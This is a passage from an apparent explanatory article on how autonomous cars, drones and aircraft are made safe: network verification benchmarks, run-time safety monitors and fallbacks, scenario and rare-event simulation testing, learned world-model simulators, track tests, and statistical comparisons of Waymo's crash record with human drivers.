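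The image-processing networks used as benchmarks are not yet comparable to those in a robotaxi. One benchmark is a version of YOLO, a popular object detector, with a much smaller core and pictures of only 52 by 52 pixels. Another uses two vision transformers, a newer type of network, reduced to two or three layers. They classify about 60 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million weights, but some of the problems set for it allow only a single pixel to change.

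Training a network so that tools can prove things about it also makes it less accurate. One benchmark uses state-of-the-art classifiers for small pictures in ten categories. Two of the networks were trained for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, which most people would struggle to see. The smaller one is right on 84 percent of the original pictures, but the best tool could prove that it stays right under all such changes for only 66 percent of them. For the equivalent network trained for changes of up to 8 levels, the figures are 57 and 35 percent.

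Driving models that turn camera images directly into steering are harder still to verify, and the 2026 benchmarks include no complete one. The closest is a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. It is joined to a second network that generates the images, so the verification tool has to consider only four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two that vary the scene. The proof then has clearly defined inputs, but it covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator never produces an image of a fuel truck on the taxiway, the proof doesn't apply when one is there.

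Users also need a reason to trust the tool. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or reported a counterexample without supplying it, and one early prototype did so 955 times. The winner did so once and solved 3,164 problems. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also change the answer to a borderline problem. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

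### What stands in for a definition of "pedestrian"

Since nobody can fully define "pedestrian", a solver has no exact property to prove. For ACAS Xu, "the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left" can be written as a range of distances and angles, but no range of pixel values corresponds to "a man on crutches, partly hidden by a van".

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one picture and prove that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel is allowed to change by a small amount. This is useful if an attacker might tamper with the image or the camera is noisy, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian turning sideways, which changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. One 2026 benchmark tests robustness to camera movement, with shifts as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robustness proof also doesn't show that the network's answer is correct,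 so the network may be consistently wrong.

Engineers therefore set requirements for the data. Suppose they describe each picture of a pedestrian by four kinds of lighting, three of weather, five of posture or equipment, three degrees of concealment and four distances, which makes 720 combinations. About 300 independent pictures without a miss would give 95 percent confidence that the miss rate for one combination is below 1 percent, so testing all 720 takes about 216,000 pictures. If the engineers only require each pair of values to appear, such as crutches with rain, there are 143 pairs to cover, and one picture covers ten of them. This takes far fewer pictures, but the network could still miss pedestrians on crutches in rain at night without anyone noticing.

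The numbers are of little use if the pictures are nearly identical, like consecutive video frames. The Department of Defense guidebook calls for test data independent of the training data and for regular updates as conditions change. It also calls for developers to record where the data came from and to state acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment.

Accuracy also depends on location. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark includes a network that classified 96 percent of German signs correctly, but only 88 percent of Belgian and 82 percent of Chinese ones, even though its designers had removed the types of sign that Germany doesn't have. A company that takes its cars to a new country needs test pictures from that country.

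Engineers can also measure robustness without proving it, by adding blur, darkness or artificial rain to the test pictures and recording how much the miss rate rises. If light rain doubles the miss rate, they might collect more rainy pictures or keep the cars off the road in rain. The weakness of all these measures is that engineers choose the categories and can overlook one.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

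A run-time monitor can limit the harm from a component that nobody has fully verified. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design for this called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the system in normal conditions. A switch hands control to a simpler controller before the system reaches a state from which the simpler one couldn't bring it back to safety.

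The mine-inspection drone from the hazard analysis could use this design. At its top speed of 3 metres per second, it needs 3.85 metres to react and stop with a 1-metre margin. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the drone may fly another 0.3 metres between checks, so the monitor has to start braking at 4.15 metres. However a neural network plans the route, the engineers need to verify only the distance sensor, the monitor, the switch and the braking controller to claim that the drone won't fly into a wall ahead.

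ASTM International's standard F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021, applies a version of this approach to unmanned aircraft. Under the standard, engineers place a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around the complex function, so they can concentrate their most rigorous checks on these simpler parts.

A monitor can also check a requirement that is easier to specify. There is no complete specification for detecting a pedestrian, but detecting a solid object within stopping distance comes much closer to having one, and a laser sensor can often do this without classifying the object. However, the car may brake for steam or a drifting plastic bag. A monitor could also use the RSS distance as a limit, since it applies to any planning software.

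Other monitors check the assumptions behind a proof. If the car's wheels start to slip, a monitor could lower the assumed braking rate from 4 to 3 m/s² and raise the following distance from 58 to 86 metres. Engineers have to test the monitors too. In the space-debris project that Farrell and colleagues describe, engineers deliberately introduced faults into a robotic gripper's system and showed that the monitors could detect them.

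Monitors make a system more complex and use some of its computing power. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. A boundary based only on distance to a wall has one dimension, but for a car at a junction, the boundary depends on the position, speed and likely path of everyone nearby.

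### The F-16 that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, lose their sense of direction or concentrate too long on a target. The US Air Force has attributed about a quarter of its F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. In 2014 it began fitting the jets with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS).

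The system continually predicts the path the jet would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to come too close to the ground, the system takes control, flies that path, and then returns control to the pilot.

The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions". Avoiding collisions came last because pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interfering. The designers therefore had to limit nuisance activations, in which the system takes over although the pilot has the situation under control. Tests with pilots suggested that the system could wait until about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still recover the aircraft. By then, a pilot aware of the ground would already have pulled up.

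A simplified calculation shows why the timing matters. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 210 metres of height during a 5 g pull-up. It descends at 125 metres per second, so a system that acts 1.5 seconds early adds about 190 metres, and the pilot can begin to pull up no lower than about 400 metres. Acting five seconds early would raise that limit to about 840 metres and interrupt many ordinary attack runs.

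In 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up. By the early 2020s the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Nobody can be sure that all of them would have died without it, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has very little chance, so the evidence is much stronger than for most safety features.

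Avoiding collisions with the ground suited a monitor unusually well because the ground doesn't move, engineers understand how an F-16 flies, and pulling up is nearly always safe. A car in a city has no manoeuvre that is as consistently safe.

Other monitors also need a limit on false activations. Suppose a robotaxi gets into real danger once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor brakes hard for no reason once in 100 hours. There would then be 100 false alarms for each real one. If one false alarm in 50 led to a rear-end crash, the monitor would cause two crashes for each danger it averted.

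### When the monitor has the same fault

A monitor that relies on the same sensor as the main controller will fail when that sensor fails. In December 2024, Amazon delivery drones crashed after a false altitude reading led them to cut their motors in the air. A monitor that allowed the motors to stop only at zero height would not have prevented the crashes if it had relied on the same reading.

The consequences are worse if the monitor itself can do harm. Boeing's 737 MAX had a function that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. It used one sensor at a time, and when a sensor gave false readings on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, the function repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

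Engineers can give the monitor a sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as an air-pressure altimeter alongside a laser. They can also check whether a reading is physically possible. For example, a drone that was 66 metres up a tenth of a second ago can't have landed. This check would catch a sudden jump but not a reading that drifts slowly towards zero. Separate power supplies and programming teams remove other shared causes of failure, but they cost more.

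### Fallbacks that cause harm

Once a monitor detects a problem, the system needs a fallback. A car's fallback is usually to stop, but this can be dangerous on a motorway. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s comes to rest after about six seconds and 78 metres, and is then an obstacle in a live lane. If the next safe place to pull over is 400 metres away, the car needs at least 16 seconds of working steering, sensing and power to reach it, so the designers have to provide backups that last that long.

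Pulling over or stopping can also do harm. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman while pulling over, and Waymo cars blocked traffic when they stopped during a power cut there in December 2025. The car therefore needs more than one fallback and a way to choose between them using whatever sensors still work.

Abeywickrama and colleagues used two model checkers to analyse a nuclear inspection robot. If radiation rises above a first threshold, the robot slows down. If it rises above a second, the robot halts, ignores commands from its operator and waits for someone to retrieve it. Engineers can prove that the robot will always do this, but it stops where the radiation is high. A person may then have to go in after it, even though the main reason to send a robot is to protect people from radiation. A better fallback might be to back out along the route it came by, unless a fault affects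 its steering or navigation.

A drone can't just stop in flight. It has to hover, fly home or land, and each option needs something that may be unavailable. Hovering uses up the battery, flying home requires navigation, and landing requires clear ground. Engineers can set a rule in advance, for example that the flood-relief drone lands at the nearest of several surveyed sites when it has just enough battery left to get there with a reserve. They also have to decide what it should do if people are standing on the site.

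A weapon's fallback is often to abort the attack, but this becomes impossible some time before impact. Suppose a loitering munition dives at 60 degrees and 60 m/s, can pull out at 20 m/s², and receives the operator's command after a one-second delay. It loses 52 metres of height during the delay and another 90 metres in the pull-out, so the operator has to abort at least 2.7 seconds before impact. If a civilian steps out two seconds before impact, the operator can't prevent the strike. Even a successful abort leaves an aircraft with a live warhead and a limited battery, so its designers must also decide where it can safely come down.

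## Testing in simulation and on the track

Engineers can't prove how a whole car will behave in traffic, so they have to test it. They do most of this in simulation, because a simulated crash hurts nobody and a computer can run thousands of tests overnight. In scenario testing, they put the system in a chosen situation, such as a child running out from behind a van, and measure its response.

### Writing, running and scoring scenarios

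PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway automation, introduced three levels of detail for scenarios, which the international standard ISO 34502 later adopted. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a truck approaches a lane closed by cones while a car beside it blocks the next lane". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range. The truck might travel at 15 to 25 metres per second, the car might be between 10 metres behind it and 10 metres ahead, and up to five cones might have fallen over. A concrete scenario, the only kind engineers can run, has a single value for each quantity, such as a truck travelling at 22 metres per second, a car 4 metres ahead of it and two fallen cones.

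Ten values for each of six quantities give a million concrete scenarios, and two more quantities raise that to 100 million, so engineers have to choose which to test. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo chooses scenarios for emergencies that other road users cause. Waymo leaves out details that shouldn't affect the result. When a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, for instance, it hardly matters whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. Waymo also limits the number of crashes that an attentive driver would easily avoid or could never avoid, since these don't help distinguish good driving from bad. To check its selection, Waymo makes a simulated human driver respond faster or slower. If the driver's collision rate barely changes, Waymo adds more scenarios.

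ISO 34502 allows a system to be scored against either a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour or a reference driver it must match. Waymo uses a reference driver who is sober and always watching the road. The company's software must do at least as well as this driver at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries in each of 35 types of conflict, so that good results with cars can't offset bad ones with cyclists. In 2022 the software met this standard in a test of more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix.

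Test results need interpretation even when the software passes. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, Waymo's new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version because it braked early and hard instead of passing close by. Waymo judged this behaviour more cautious and made no change, since the software still met the criteria. That judgement may well have been right, but a company can explain away almost any bad result after seeing it.

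Engineers also need to estimate what their scenarios leave out. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road tests in which a safety driver had taken over, and 106 of them had no counterpart in its set of scenarios. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but a set that lacks a quarter of the events in a new sample is far from complete. Engineers can check whether the set has improved by comparing it with another sample. As with the pictures of pedestrians, if about 300 new events from the same streets all had counterparts in the set, that would suggest that fewer than 1 percent of such events are missing.

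### Where scenarios come from

| Source | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Crash records | Dangers that have hurt people | Many minor crashes, exact movements before impact, mistakes only a machine would make |
| Driving logs | Ordinary traffic and near misses, with exact movements | Very rare events, and places the fleet hasn't driven |
| Expert lists | Known weaknesses, and events that haven't happened yet | Anything the experts didn't think of |
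| Automatic search | Failures of this particular software | How likely they are, and often failures unlike those already found |

A set of test scenarios made for one city may not suit another. When Waymo expanded from suburban Chandler, Arizona, its logs showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. In San Francisco, crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times as common. Engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd or jumps out of the back of a delivery truck.

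Traffic replayed from logs also can't react to the new software. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) calls this a "causal gap". If the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive through it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company handles this after a safety driver takes over. Engineers restart the software from the car's recorded position and speed, and check whether its path overlaps anyone else's. If it does, they may have to simulate how the other driver would have responded, so the result depends on a model of human behaviour.

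An automatic search program keeps changing a simulated scenario until the car crashes. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, warn that searches based on reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, tend to return to failures they have already found. The simulated drivers may also behave unlike people. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that real vehicles brake harder as a collision approaches, while vehicles simulated by two other crash generators mostly keep accelerating. A car adjusted to avoid crashes with such drivers may handle ordinary drivers worse. Search is better for discovering new scenarios than for comparing software versions, which requires a fixed set of scenarios.

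### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure

Suppose a car crashes in one simulated run in a million. If engineers estimate the crash rate *p* from *n* runs drawn from ordinary traffic, the standard error of their estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is about 1/√(*np*). To get this down to 10 percent, they need about 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million runs.

Rare-event sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimated crash rate for the change. Suppose the car crashes whenever the vehicle ahead brakes hard just as another cuts in from the next lane. In ordinary traffic, each event happens independently in one run in 1,000, so they coincide in one run in a million. If engineers make each happen in one run in ten, they coincide in one run in a hundred, and 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes.

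To correct the estimate, engineers give each run a weight *w*, which is its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test. They add up the weights of the runs that ended in a crash and divide by the total number of runs:

estimated crash rate = (sum of *w* over all crashes) / *n*

Hard braking and cutting in are each 100 times as common in the test as in real traffic, so each crash has a weight of 1/10,000. The weights of a hundred crashes add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 10,000 runs gives a crash rate of one in a million again. This is the ideal case, because every crash has the same weight.

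The correction fails if the model of ordinary traffic is wrong. For example, real drivers may cut in because someone has just braked, so the two events may coincide once in 100,000 runs rather than once in a million, as the model assumes. The estimated crash rate is then ten times too low, and more runs won't reveal the error.

Uneven weights can also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the car also hits stopped motorcycles in fog once in a million ordinary runs, but the altered traffic makes this ten times rarer, so each of these crashes has a weight of 10. The chance that 10,000 runs include one is about one in a thousand, so engineers will nearly always report half the true crash rate, with an estimated error of only 10 percent. If the runs do include one, the estimated crash rate jumps to about one in a thousand. Engineers can draw half the runs from ordinary traffic, which keeps every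 weight at 2 or below but roughly doubles the number of runs they need. They would probably still miss the motorcycle crashes, so they need a separate search for unknown failures.

Engineers also have to know which situations to make more common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to find them. Nearly all driving is uneventful, so the researchers removed the moments that didn't matter for safety from the training data. They then drove a real car among simulated vehicles on urban and highway test tracks, and reported that the method sped up evaluation by 1,000 to 100,000 times. The method reduces the number of tests needed, but the estimated crash rate is still only as accurate as the traffic model. Because the other vehicles were simulated, the experiment didn't test whether the car's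 sensors would detect real ones.

Test traffic that exposes one car's weaknesses may rarely expose another's. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extended dense reinforcement learning to traffic that adapts to the car under test. A later simulator, TeraSim, is designed to find unsafe events that nobody anticipated.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They excluded crashes that lacked records or involved unsuitable vehicles or roads, which left 72. They then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software replaced the driver who had started the conflict in 52 simulations and a driver who had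 to respond in 39.

In the role of the driver who started the conflict, the software avoided all 52 crashes. This was largely to be expected, because the software doesn't normally speed or run red lights and so was unlikely to start the same conflict. As the responding driver, it avoided 82 percent of the crashes and made another 10 percent less severe. In the remaining 8 percent, another vehicle hit the software's vehicle from behind, as in the original crash.

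The drivers in the original crashes were a weak benchmark, since police reported that many of them were impaired. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), which Waymo first released in 2022, instead compared Waymo's software with the attentive reference driver in the 16 cases where the software had to brake or swerve urgently. The study simulated the reference driver braking, swerving left and swerving right from the speed and position that Waymo's software had reached when each emergency began.

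In simulation, Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, while the reference driver avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84 percent. Only two crashes separate them, and if they were equally good, both crashes would favour Waymo a quarter of the time by chance. Waymo's software never had the higher injury risk, which is stronger evidence, but each crash had only one reconstruction and one simulated outcome. A set of human drivers' crashes also cannot include the kinds peculiar to automated cars, such as the one in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

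Of the 39 responding cases, three were collisions from behind and 16 needed urgent action. In the other 20, the software had avoided the conflict by driving cautiously beforehand. A test that starts with the emergency already under way would not measure that caution.

### Checking the simulator

Before each launch of a driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on a track, using the same software and soft dummies that the car can safely hit. It requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. In most scenarios, the simulated car must also be level with the real one or ahead of it, so that any simulation error makes the software look worse. When Kusano and colleagues ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision score usually changed by no more than 1.5 percent of the scenarios in a group.

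A simulator can produce the right number of collisions in the wrong scenarios. Suppose the real and simulated cars each hit 7 of 70 dummies, but the real car hits scooter riders by day and the simulated one hits pedestrians at night. The simulator is then wrong in 14 scenarios and has missed every real collision. Engineers therefore have to compare the results scenario by scenario, including how each run unfolded. Both cars might stop one metre short of a dummy even though the simulated car detected it half a second too early and braked too gently. Those two errors cancel out on a dry track but might not in rain.

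Even if the 70 were a random sample and all 70 outcomes matched, the simulator could still be wrong in about 4 percent of scenarios at 95 percent confidence, or more than 500 of Waymo's 13,000. The dummies also represent only pedestrians and cyclists, while 52 percent of the scenarios involve a conflict with another vehicle.

### Simulators that learn from video

Older simulators use streets and physics that engineers have programmed. Others rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions, but the images degrade if the car strays too far from the original route. A learned world model generates new sensor images as the car moves. In February, Waymo (2026) announced one based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that produces camera and lidar data. Engineers can use it to simulate a tornado or an elephant in the road, which a fleet could almost never record. The announcement does not include a measure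 of how well the simulated outcomes match real ones.

Developers often judge these models by how realistic their video looks. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports such scores on a public benchmark, and Xiaomi also uses the model to test its driving software. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) questions whether a better visual score means a better simulator. These models learn mainly from recordings of ordinary driving, which contain few hard swerves, so their images may be least reliable when a car tries to avoid a crash.

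Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, measured the difference between looking right and responding correctly. They gave two openly available models the same kinds of driving commands in 400 short clips:

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual error score (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Clips that followed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
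| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| How long the average error stayed within half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Of the two models, Vista had the better visual score but followed commands worse. Neither model stayed within half a lane for the six seconds or so that a car can need to stop from motorway speed, and both handled starting and stopping badly. These figures may not apply to newer models. They also come from a network that estimates the car's path from video, with an average error of 0.77 metres even on real footage.

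Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for such simulators. At the lowest level, the video only has to look plausible. The middle levels require the simulator to respond to the car's actions, refuse situations outside its declared limits, and let engineers distinguish its errors from those of the driving software. They would count its results as safety evidence only at the highest level, where good performance in simulation has been shown to predict good performance in the real world. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a general method for detecting when a simulator is operating outside its limits.

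Some recent results are more encouraging. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared how driving software responded to real images and to simulated versions of them. The positions it planned to reach after four seconds differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0 percent of frames. The software replanned about every half-second, so a decision would differ roughly once a minute. A different decision might be harmless on an empty road but could determine whether the car hits a child. The comparison also provides little evidence about images generated after the car has left its recorded path.

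*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) isolated the effect of the images in another way, by swapping a learned simulator for one that reconstructs recorded scenes while keeping the driving software, traffic and starting conditions the same. Any consistent difference in driving must then come from the simulated sensors, though similar driving in both simulators wouldn't show that either one matches real roads.

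Computing power is another limit. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports using two graphics processors to generate four frames a second in real time for seven cameras. A car travelling at 25 metres per second moves more than six metres between frames, so this frame rate is too coarse for testing last-moment braking.

### What the track does best

A track test uses real tyres, brakes, sensors and computers, so it can reveal errors in a simulation's assumptions. If a car brakes less sharply on a wet track than engineers assumed, they have to rerun every wet-road simulation that used the old braking value.

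Closed ranges also let engineers cause dangerous failures with nobody nearby. They can unplug a sensor, cut a drone's radio link or release a dummy load. The Amazon drones that shut off their own motors fell on such a range. Military exercises add an opponent who tries to make the system fail.

These tests still need precautions. Waymo rehearses them with only one vehicle or person moving at a time, and marks the last safe braking points and the lines that participants must not cross. Its engineers used STPA, the hazard analysis method, to design the procedure.

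The main drawback of track testing is that few tests can be run. At 20 runs a day, 13,000 scenarios would take almost two years. Heavy trucks at motorway speeds are particularly hard to test because the soft dummy vehicles can't reproduce every movement. Kusano and colleagues expect truck programmes to depend more on synthetic scenarios, so trucks may have the least track evidence even though their crashes would do the most damage. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argues that neither simulation nor real driving is enough on its own to decide whether a system is ready.

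### Signs that people are over-reading simulation results

- The company advertises billions of simulated miles but doesn't say how many different situations they contained.
- A pass rate appears as a crash rate, although nobody has weighted the scenarios by how often they occur.
- The stated margin of error covers random sampling but not mistakes in the traffic model.
- Engineers tuned the software on the same scenarios that they used for the final score.
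- The simulator matched track tests in dry daylight, and the safety case relies on it for rain at night.
- Staff investigate simulated crashes for simulator errors but accept every pass without checking.
- The main evidence of realism is a convincing video.
- The simulator or the driving software has changed since anyone last compared it with a real vehicle.

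## What miles driven and hours flown can show

Simulations and track tests predict how often a system will crash, and its record in real use can show whether the prediction was right. That record covers real sensors, real weather and real drivers rather than modeled ones. But serious accidents are rare, so even a record without any proves little until it covers a very large number of miles or hours.

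### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, and every mile carries the same small chance *r* of one. The probability of such a record is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*). The 95 percent upper bound on *r* is the value at which a record this clean would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = 3.00 and *r* = 3/*n*

A fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles could therefore still have a true rate of 3 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied this reasoning to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, and 4,000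 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take 16 months.

One death raises the bound from 3/*n* to 4.74/*n*, and the company then needs 435 million miles. Two deaths raise the bound to 6.3/*n* and the miles needed to 578 million. The same rule applies to hours flown, so confirming the drone regulators' target of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours would take 3 million hours without a death.

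Showing that a system is better than human drivers by a particular amount takes far more driving. Suppose it has 20 percent fewer deaths. Over a distance in which human drivers would have *m* deaths, it has 0.8*m* on average, and chance moves that count up or down by about √(0.8*m*). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with 95 percent confidence, the company needs a difference of about 2.5 times that variation:

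0.2*m* = 2.5 √(0.8*m*), so *m* = 125

At the 2013 rate, human driving results in 125 deaths about every 11.5 billion miles, a distance the 4,000 cars would take 57 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone was not a practical way to show safety because it could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

It takes fewer miles to show an improvement over human drivers if the system is much safer or if the events counted are more common than deaths, and Waymo's record benefits from both. A system with half the human death rate would need only about 1.1 billion miles. RAND put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a 20 percent reduction in injuries would show up after about 160 million miles.

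### The largest record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its own researchers compare the crashes it must report to the federal regulator with a human benchmark built from police crash records and traffic counts in the same places. For both, they count vehicles involved in crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

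| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges are calculated from the published rates and allow only for chance in Waymo's count, not for errors in the benchmark. The last row is based on 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the count could rise. If it doubled to 6, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

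*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists, and it covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results as 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The 2026 data also show a 96 percent reduction at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against 404 expected. The reduction is only 48 percent for rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's total.

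The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, provides an outside check. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95 percent range of 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The evidence is much thinner for some smaller categories. Waymo's rate for crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that estimate is based on three crashes and has a range of 0.38 to 3.69.

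### Is the comparison fair?

The human crash rate depends heavily on where people drive. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while its own rate hardly differs between the two (0.56 and 0.67). Its estimated reduction in crashes relative to human drivers therefore depends mostly on the benchmark. To set the benchmark, Waymo uses data from the counties it serves and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, illustrates the need for this weighting with an earlier service in San Francisco. When that service expanded from its test area to commercial rides across the county, the estimated human crash rate for its mix of streets went from below the county average to more than 30 percent above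 it.

That adjustment is reasonable, but Waymo made it. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area without that weighting, and their rate for human drivers is only 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark is five times as high. A correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and geography probably explains most of the rest. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was still about 76 percent below the lower benchmark, though that figure is based on only about five Waymo crashes.

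Unreported crashes complicate the comparison with human drivers because automated fleets have to report far more than people do. Until June 2025 the federal reporting rules for these fleets covered any physical contact, while human drivers may not report even an injury crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. The airbag comparison also shows an 82 percent reduction, with no correction for unreported crashes.

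Teoh and colleagues addressed the same problem by reading the description of each automated crash and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 159 of 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver. The result least favourable to Waymo, a crash rate 3 percent above the human rate in Austin, is based on only two Waymo crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was only 35 percent below the human rate, but gaps in police records may explain why the reduction was so small. Of the human crashes recorded there, 53 percent caused an injury, compared with 29 percent in the Phoenix data, which suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco never enter the records.

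This method depends on descriptions that the operators write. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read these descriptions and compared its answers with the data fields in the same reports. The model classified 20 of the 112 crashes in which an airbag fired as not worth reporting, and none of those 20 descriptions mentioned the airbag. A person reading only the text could make the same mistake, but Teoh and colleagues also used the airbag field.

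Robotaxis are newer than most cars on the road, so some of their advantage might come from better brakes and crash protection. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this with liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest cars, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The age of the vehicle seems to explain little of the advantage. Nobody has a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive.

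Counting every crash, whoever caused it, probably puts Waymo at a disadvantage. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 driverless crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40 percent less often, although the range for that estimate just includes no difference. A robotaxi could cause rear-end crashes by braking without warning, and a count of who struck whom would miss its role. The total includes those crashes, however, so provoking many of them would make a car's record worse.

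About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so its injury rate is lower even if it drives no better. Jang finds that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. They can't account for the lower rate of crashes of all kinds. They also can't account for the airbag results, because Waymo says its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard.

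The human benchmark still doesn't account for time of day. According to *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study, human crash rates on surface streets peak between midnight and 4 a.m. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars, the benchmark understates how often human drivers would crash if they drove the same hours.

Waymo excludes freeways from both sides of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them, so the comparison couldn't have revealed the problems with construction zones that led it to pause its freeway service in May 2026. Waymo states this limit, but people who quote the 82 percent figure often leave it out.

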